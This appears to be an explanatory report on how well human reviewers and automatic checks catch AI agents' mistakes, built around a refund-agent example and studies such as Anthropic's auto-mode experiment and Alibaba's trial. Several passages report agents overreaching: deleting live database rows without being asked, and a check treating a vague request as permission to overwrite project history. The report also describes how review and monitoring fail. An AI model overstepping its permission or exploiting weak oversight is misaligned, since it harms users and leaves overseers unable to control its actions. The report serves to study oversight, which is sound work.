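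The shop needs a larger sample if it finds any failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns systems trained by trial and error in simulations, reports that meeting a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. For its 1% limit at 95% confidence, the shop needs 299 conversations if it finds no bad refunds and 473 if it finds one. The shop should choose the sample size beforehand, because extending the sample after each disappointing result makes a false pass more likely.

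Ordinary code can reduce the number of conversations people need to read. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* explains that if developers can prove a program fails only in cases of a certain kind, which make up a share w of all cases, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate in those cases. Suppose the payment system blocks every refund larger than the purchase price, except on the 10% of orders that involve vouchers. To support an overall overpayment rate below 0.1%, the shop only has to show a rate below 1% on voucher orders. This takes 299 voucher conversations without an overpayment, instead of 2,995 conversations from all orders.

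### When a clean sample misleads

These sums assume that conversations fail independently, that the agent's future work resembles the sample, and that the reader notices every failure.

Agents' errors often have a common cause. Suppose that on one day in 100 the order system returns old records and every refund goes wrong. The overall failure rate is 1%, but a sample of 299 conversations from a single day has a 99% chance of containing no failures. If the shop took one conversation from each of 299 different days, that chance would be about 5%. It is therefore worth some extra effort to spread the sample over days, customers and types of claim.

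Drift causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop reads ten conversations a day for a month, and a new model starts getting 5% of refunds wrong three days before the end. Only 30 of the 300 conversations come from the new model, so there is a 21% chance that all 30 are fine. The shop would then conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, even though the current rate is 5%. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), statistical limits on the risk from agents that carry out tasks in several steps rest on assumptions that audits do not test, including the assumption that results carry over to a new setting.

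Reviewers also miss failures. In one controlled experiment, their catch rate was 13.6%. If an agent failed in 1% of conversations, a reviewer with that catch rate would notice failures in only 0.136% of them, so the shop would need about 2,200 apparently clean conversations, instead of 299, for the same assurance.

### What a check and a reviewer can remove

Reading a sample after the event leaves most errors in place. To remove more of them, the shop can have an automatic check escalate suspicious refunds to a person before the money goes out. If the agent makes E errors, the check escalates a share s of them, and the person corrects a share c of those, then

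errors left = E × (1 − s × c).

If 1,000 tasks contain 50 errors and the check escalates 30 of them, a reviewer who corrects 90% of the escalated errors removes 27, leaving 23 of the original 50. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer removes only about four, leaving 46. These numbers are illustrative and leave out cases where a reviewer turns a correct refund into a wrong one.

That assumption matters most when the reviewer is poor at catching errors. The check will also escalate some correct refunds, say 170, which makes 200 reviews in total. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of those 170, the three or four new errors almost cancel out the four corrections.

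Because the formula multiplies s by c, improving one helps little while the other is low. If a better check escalated 40 of the errors, the careful reviewer would leave 14 instead of 23, but the weak one would still leave about 45. Even a perfect reviewer cannot catch errors that the check does not escalate.

### Choosing how much to review

To use the formula, an organisation has to find out which errors its check would escalate and how many reviews this would take. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, propose a procedure for this in *READY or Not*. The procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), evaluates the agent, the escalation rule and the reviewer as a single system.

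Let q be the share of cases that go out without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole system is

R = q × a + (1 − q) × h.

The review burden is 1 − q, and the cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus 1 − q times the cost of a review. In the example above, 800 refunds go out without review and 20 of them are wrong, so q is 0.8 and a is 0.975. With the careful reviewer, 197 of the 200 reviewed refunds are right after review, so h is 0.985 and R is 0.977, which matches the 23 errors in 1,000. With the weak reviewer, h is still 0.87 because most of the escalated refunds were right to begin with, so h can be high even when the catch rate is very low.

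READY starts by running the agent on cases with known answers and recording a signal that might reveal mistakes, such as the agent's stated confidence. Cases below a chosen confidence threshold go to a person. The organisation uses half of the cases to find the cheapest threshold that meets its target for R, then applies the same threshold to the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the estimate for R on that second half, at 95% confidence, meets the target. Testing on new cases matters because a threshold that just meets the target on the first half often fails on the second. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half, 95% of their thresholds qualified on the second, compared with 46% when they added no margin.

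They tried READY on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first half of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601). At the shop's price of about a dollar per review, the difference would come to $96 per 1,000 cases, and clinicians' time costs much more.

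Some systems' signals were of little use. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence and reached the target only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed just 10.9% review and scored 76.2%, but the lower end of its estimate was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Chatrath and colleagues also sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review and used the confidence threshold for the rest. This did about as well as confidence alone, with an average review burden of 48.9% compared with 53.0%. A shop might similarly do well by escalating every claim that an item arrived broken.

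A target of 76% still lets almost a quarter of cases go wrong. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. The review burden also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while reaching the right verdict, like a refund agent that skips the customer's confirmation. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review burden from 53.0% to 69.8%.

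No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They also report the lowest value of this share, h, at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. The catch rates that reviewers would need follow from the paper's accuracy figures. Sonnet 5 had answered about 61 of its 111 escalated cases correctly, so reviewers who added no errors would have to correct about 14 of the other 50, or 28%. For GPT-5.4, they would have to correct about 56%. Neither system would qualify if reviewers caught 13.6% of errors.

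### A guarantee for answers that nobody reviews

READY gives an estimate for one rule that the organisation has already chosen. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to compare many rules on the same data and still guarantee the quality of the one selected.

In this setting, one model proposes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, for up to T rounds. An escalation rule consists of a threshold s and a round limit m. The system releases the first answer that scores at least s within m rounds. If no answer does, it sends the task to a human expert.

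A higher threshold or more rounds may not make the released answers better, so experts have to judge some of them. For each pilot task, the organisation picks one of its candidate thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert marks each passing answer as right or wrong. The pilot ends after a fixed number n of these evaluations, however many errors the experts find. The organisation still counts tasks with no passing answer when it estimates how much work each rule would automate.

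For each rule, the organisation counts the evaluated answers that the rule would have released, R, and the errors among them, B. It then calculates how likely B or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were α, the highest rate it can tolerate. A very small probability is evidence that the rule's true error rate is below α. Among the rules that pass this test, the organisation picks the one that automates the most work. If none passes, it sends every task to an expert.

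The theorem concerns r, the probability that the chosen rule releases an answer on a new task, and b, the probability that it releases a wrong one. It states that

P(b ≤ αr) ≥ 1 − δ.

If α is 5% and δ is 10%, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a rule under which no more than 5% of released answers are wrong. The guarantee holds for any fixed n, but with a small pilot the procedure will often approve nothing.

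The proof first shows that the evaluated answers are a fair sample of those that pass, because pilot tasks are independent and the pilot stops at a set number of evaluations. The number of errors among a rule's R answers therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in R tosses of a biased coin, so a rule with an error rate of α or more produces a test result of u or less with probability at most u. Testing many rules raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the last step uses a standard correction, the weighted Holm method, to keep the chance of approving any bad rule at or below δ. Sending everything to experts releases no answers, so it meets the standard automatically.

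With a single rule and no observed errors, this reduces to the sampling calculation above. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the organisation needs 45 clean answers, the same number as in *CORE-RL*. If it chooses among 30 rules (three thresholds combined with ten round limits), it needs at most 88 clean answers for a rule that allows all ten rounds.

The theorem assumes that pilot tasks and later tasks are independent draws from the same population, that both models stay the same, and that the organisation fixes the candidate rules and the size of the pilot in advance. It also defines a correct answer as one the expert judges correct. It doesn't require the verifier's scores to be accurate, or the rounds within a task to be independent. A poor verifier reduces how much work the organisation can safely automate, but the guarantee still holds.

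Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. Answers were right 53.6% of the time after one round and 88.65% after ten, so releasing them all would have broken the 5% limit. Over 30 repetitions, the method automated an average of 2.5% of new questions with 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Rules that simply trusted the verifier, releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, automated 77–87% of questions, but their error rates of 5.7–8.2% were above the limit.

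The 30 repetitions provide less evidence about the error rate than their number might suggest, because they shared the same 1,000 test questions and nearly always chose the same rule, or none. That rule released 250 answers, of which three were wrong. This puts the true error rate at no more than about 3% at 95% confidence, which is still within the limit.

If marking an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, 5,000 evaluations would save expert time overall only after about 20,700 further tasks. But much of this marking went on thresholds that the method rejected. The threshold it selected was a perfect verifier score, which few answers achieved, so only about one evaluation in eight concerned it. An organisation that committed to this threshold beforehand could probably manage with a few hundred evaluations, but it would risk choosing the wrong threshold.

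The number of expert evaluations needed depends heavily on how far the error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 evaluations when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was one point below. They prove that no method can avoid this growth, which is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap. More AI output can't replace the experts, because it doesn't show which answers they would reject.

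### Changing tasks, tired reviewers and wrong labels

Neither method protects against changes in the tasks or the agent. The financial test offers some reassurance about harder questions. On 1,476 of these, the strict rule still had an error rate of only 1.48%, although the share it automated fell to 18.29%. The looser rules did much worse, and 13.46% of first-round answers that scored at least 0.90 were wrong. But these questions came from the same collection, and nobody was trying to fool the verifier, as a customer seeking a large discount might.

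According to Chatrath and colleagues, an organisation can recalculate from its old results if only the target or the cost of review changes, but it has to run the agent again if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes. A release gate could enforce the rerun. Chatrath and colleagues do not explain how an organisation would notice that the kind of case has changed. For an organisation that replaces its model every few months, the cost of a new pilot each time may be the main objection to either method.

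Tired reviewers are a more serious problem for READY, because it treats h as constant however many cases people review. Suppose the shop lowers its threshold for suspicion, so that the check escalates 600 refunds instead of 200 and catches 40 of the 50 errors instead of 30. If the extra work reduces the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 60%, 26 errors remain instead of 23, and the shop has paid for 400 more reviews. Chatrath and colleagues varied h but did not link it to workload. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average review burden from 53.0% to 76.3%, which in practice could tire reviewers further. The shop could measure the catch rate by slipping refunds it knows to be wrong into the queue at different times of day.

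Cho and Sun's guarantee covers only released answers, so it doesn't depend on the people who handle escalated tasks. This also limits its usefulness, because about three-quarters of the questions in the financial test went to experts, and the guarantee holds no matter how many mistakes those experts make. Fatigue can still affect the guarantee through the pilot, because someone has to grade as many as 5,000 answers.

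If experts miss errors in the pilot, the guarantee still limits the errors they would notice, but the true error rate may be higher. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong answers and never reject a right one. A 5% limit on the errors they notice then allows a true error rate of up to 8.3%. If they catch only 13.6% of wrong answers, the same limit allows about 37%. Experts who wrongly reject good answers do less harm, because they only make the method more cautious.

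The financial test shows how uncertain labels can be. Its "expert evaluations" came from an automatic grader, a review by an AI model, and a researcher who settled ambiguous cases. The review changed the grades of 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right and only 190 from right to wrong. Many of the changes were justified, since the grader had mishandled details such as minus signs and some of the reference answers were wrong. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. A shop cannot drop its ambiguous refund claims, and these may well be the ones its experts disagree on.

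## Controlled experiments on how well people check agents

The 13.6% catch rate in the calculations above comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Across other experiments, people have stopped between about 40% and 76% of an agent's bad actions. This spread suggests how the shop might set up a reviewer's job and how much to expect from it.

### One dangerous command per session

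Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer for permission before doing either. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching new sessions on most plans to "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the developer.

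Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

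The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check stopped 937 of them (89%). With this many testers, the human figure could plausibly be off by only about two percentage points either way due to chance.

The testers also added very little to the check. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they blocked only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. The formula for errors left after review needs the reviewer's catch rate on the cases that reach the reviewer, which may be quite different from the overall rate. It could also be higher than the overall rate, since someone who sees only a few suspicious commands might read them more closely than the testers did.

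Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. In any case, fatigue cannot be the main problem here, because even testers early in their sessions missed about five in six dangerous commands.

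Anthropic was testing its own product. It does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in the experiment.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the version of the check at that time wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.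 For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a check with these error rates would block nearly five harmless actions for every dangerous one. That is tolerable in coding, where the agent can usually try something else, but a customer whose valid refund is blocked has to complain or give up. Anthropic concedes in the earlier post that the check is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison (2026), a software commentator, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

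### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The harm scale ran from 0, for reversible harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. The agent took an action rated 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

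This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the experiment's because developers chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for the jobs that worried them, such as changes to a live database. Those sessions would then have been more dangerous whichever mode they used.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones, the reported percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions or the share flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

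A model grader may also make the same mistakes as the check. If both tend to treat a vague request as permission, the grader will count some actions the check wrongly allowed as things the user asked for, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. It would have helped to have people grade a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

### Rules that people write in advance

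If people are bad at answering an agent's prompts, they might do better by setting rules before it starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. The study was preregistered, meaning Yan published the planned analysis before collecting the data.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as dealing with email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

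- 34 people approved or refused every action
- 44 people had a model that let eight actions through and asked them about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones
- 35 people first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information)

People who approved every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach, those with the model stopped 53.9%, and those who had written rules stopped 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers stopped 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the model group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the original random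 assignment, but the result was similar without them.

The rules had so little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 were approved by a person and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know what would come up during the day, so it was understandable that they preferred to decide case by case.

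It is less clear why rule-writers approved more overreach than people who had written no rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risky cases. But the comparison covers only actions that participants had chosen to be asked about, and those who made that choice may have been more permissive to begin with. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor way to judge a permission system.

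The group with the model also provides a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and the model had flagged every overreaching action, yet they refused slightly less of the overreach than people who saw all 18. Any overreach that got through in this experiment did so because a person approved it. Automatic checks are not always this thorough. Yan notes that outside researchers have found failures in Anthropic's checks beyond those in the company's own tests.

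### Why one group caught 60% and another 14%

Yan's participants refused overreaching actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's participants still approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing more of everything. Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start.

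A more likely reason is that bad actions were common in Yan's simulated day. Someone who has refused two actions in one morning expects a third, while a tester who has approved forty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Yan's prompts were also easier to understand because they described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved prompts that showed a command without its effects. For instance, a user who agrees to run a routine-looking setup script approves whatever code the script contains.

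Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done when each prompt interrupted them, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant.

Finally, the two figures count different things. A participant who refused a lounge pass may simply not have wanted one. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of participants approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. Excluding that call, participants refused about 68% of the overreach. Personal taste matters much less when a command is clearly dangerous.

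In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the prompt showed, though nobody has varied all these conditions one at a time. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them harmful. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

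The participants were in four groups of 20. The first saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with a sentence that connected the action to the steps behind it, such as where the data in the file came from. Participants approved 55.0% of harmful requests in the first group, 43.3% in the second, 32.5% in the third and 24.2% in the fourth.

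| Experiment | Bad actions | What the prompt showed | Bad actions stopped | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A command | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, people asked every time | 7 of 18 | The action in plain language | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, first group | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fourth group | 6 of 12 | Instructions, history and consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% |

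Even with the least informative prompts, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped three times as large a share of bad actions as Anthropic's testers. This supports the idea that people catch more bad actions when they see them often and have no other task. Better information raised the share stopped by about 31 percentage points, mostly by showing people more facts. Connecting the facts for them reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study was not preregistered, and each group was small.

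Better prompts also cost more. The median decision took 16 seconds in the first group and 33 in the fourth, so approving 1,000 refunds a day at those speeds would take about nine hours instead of four and a half. Suppose ten of the refunds are wrong. At the rates in the table, the fuller prompt would stop about three more of them, but employees would refuse about 140 valid refunds instead of 80. (The difference in refusals of good actions was only seven out of 120, so it may be due to chance.)

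In practice, an employee who sees one wrong refund in a hundred would probably refuse fewer valid refunds and miss more of the wrong ones. Anthropic's figure, despite its limits, is therefore probably the better guide for routine approvals. The higher figures are closer to what a shop could expect from someone reviewing a short queue of doubtful claims with all the evidence in front of them.

### Running checks that miss the defect

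People have to judge an agent's finished work as well as answer permission prompts about single actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

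One of the hidden defects, which would have mattered to the refund shop, was in code that had to keep a running total of a customer's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not necessarily reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They did at least one extra check in 65 tasks, but in many tasks they only reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 tasks they tested something specific to the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, though they misread that evidence in five of the 35.

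Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. A record that an employee opened the file, ran the tests and felt sure of the result is therefore poor evidence that the work is correct. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it.

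A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its test, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study. Success rates also varied widely with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

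*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's trace to make it easier to inspect, with 12 employees of a large technology firm in the final study. According to Hossain and colleagues, a design that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence. A shop that gives its reviewers a better display should still measure how many wrong refunds they catch.

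### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

These experiments show what people miss in a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over months and years. To catch an agent's mistakes, people need to know the work well and think critically about it. But they get less practice as the agent does more, and newcomers may never learn the work at all.

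Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argued that when a machine handles the routine cases, its operator gets out of practice but still has to take over in the rare cases that are hardest. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because they produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone can follow, and because the same person has to both use and supervise the agent.

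They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to scrutinise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The loop is plausible, but none of the experiments here tests it.

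Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. The experiments bear on some of them, mostly indirectly.

| Remedy | What the shop could do | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before they approve | Have the employee judge a claim before seeing the agent's draft | None in these experiments |
| Ask for fewer and clearer decisions | Let the agent settle small refunds, and show full evidence for the rest | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals with more evidence; Yan found no gain from fewer prompts |
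| Monitor the quality of reviews | Plant refunds that are known to be wrong ("canaries") and see who catches them | Dissanayake and colleagues saw better results after participants learned how they had done |
| Train people and keep them in practice | Have employees handle some claims without the agent | Better programmers caught more defects, but nobody tested practice |
| Limit fatigue | Schedule breaks and rotate staff | Anthropic found lower catch rates late in sessions, but did not test breaks |
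| Design the job around good reviewing | Drop targets for the number of approvals | None in these experiments |

The evidence on monitoring looks the most promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. The increase may overstate the effect of feedback at work, because participants had also gained practice, and one suspected a trap after seeing the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data against staff.

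Breaks may help less than hoped, because even if rest restored Anthropic's testers to their early performance, they would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands. The shop would first need to make the prompts easier to judge or wrong refunds easier to find.

The long-term claim about skill remains largely untested for agents. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and none of the experiments followed the same people for months. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support one premise of the claim, that skill matters. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. If using agents had eroded people's skills, those with more experience of agents might have done worse than others, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the study had 36 participants and they rated their own experience.

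Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies do not show that employees who approve refunds for a year become worse at spotting wrong ones. To show that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work with or without an agent and later test both groups on the same errors.

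Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say these wouldn't solve the problem, because an explanation can mislead and no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the work.

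### What earlier research found about people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, done before agents became common and mostly on older, non-generative systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

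Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the results varied widely between studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

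Both analyses measure overall task performance rather than a catch rate, but they are still relevant to the shop. If the agent applies the returns policy better than the employee does, routine approval by the employee could lower accuracy as well as cost money. An employee may still need to approve large payments so that somebody is accountable for them, even if approval doesn't reduce mistakes.

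In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. At the shop, the agent might look up the order and calculate the refund, while an employee decides whether a photograph really shows a broken lamp. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a pattern for new experiments to test, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

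## Randomised trials in working organisations

The experiments described so far did not involve real customers, and trials inside working organisations are scarcer. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The most detailed field evidence comes from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, where customer-service workers supervised an agent much like the refund agent.

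### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

Alibaba built its agent around a large language model in May 2024. The agent identified the customer's problem, asked follow-up questions and applied a solution from the company's standard procedures. It dealt only with standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats analysed in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba.

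The company randomly selected 647 workers and divided them by employee number. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the agent on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, which seem to include those from the two-week baseline before the trial. Wang and colleagues compared the change in each group's results from that baseline.

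The routing software assigned chats to workers without regard to the workers' current performance, and Alibaba labelled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the agent. Workers had about three chats open at once. Monitoring software escalated a chat to the supervising worker if it detected that the customer was frustrated or that the request had gone beyond the agent's abilities. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. Once a worker took over a chat, they finished it.

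The workers were remote gig workers paid a fixed rate per chat. On unsuitable chats, a quality bonus multiplied that rate. On suitable chats, Wang and colleagues say workers were paid by volume whether they or the agent did the work, and mention no bonus.

The table shows the effect of giving workers the agent, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Chats | Duration | Customers who came back about the same problem within a week | Rating out of 5 |
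|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1% shorter (1.8 to 4.5) | +0.3 percentage points (−0.5 to 1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Suitable for the agent | 15.5% shorter (10.0 to 20.6) | +2.3 points (−0.6 to 5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Unsuitable, handled by people | 1.8% shorter (0.4 to 3.1) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) |

The agent saved time, but customers liked it less. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made little difference to whether problems got solved, because the rise in repeat contacts on suitable chats was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky, because the rise was 2.5 points and significant when they analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day.

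As in the case IBM described, neither measure would reveal refunds that were too generous. Only 17% of chats received a rating at all.

The agent also seems to have improved chats it took no part in. Each of these became only slightly shorter, but they made up 94% of the total and account for roughly two-thirds of the time saved. Treated workers switched away from these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed up workers' attention. The pay scheme may also have contributed, if workers concentrated on the chats where quality earned them a bonus.

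### Whether stepping in helped

The results above are good evidence about deploying an agent together with its supervisors, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent. The evidence on human intervention is much weaker, since Alibaba did not randomise which chats people took over.

Wang and colleagues studied intervention by matching 11,069 of the agent's chats with chats that workers in the other group had handled alone. The paired chats were similar in features such as the type of problem, the customer's history and the mood of the first message. A person had taken over from the agent in 65% of its chats.

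| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (−1.4 to 2.2) | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.17) |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points (1.9 to 10.1) | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (−6.9 to 0.5) | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) |
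| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (−2.4 to 1.2) | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) |

(The paper gives the last change in duration as 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 48%.)

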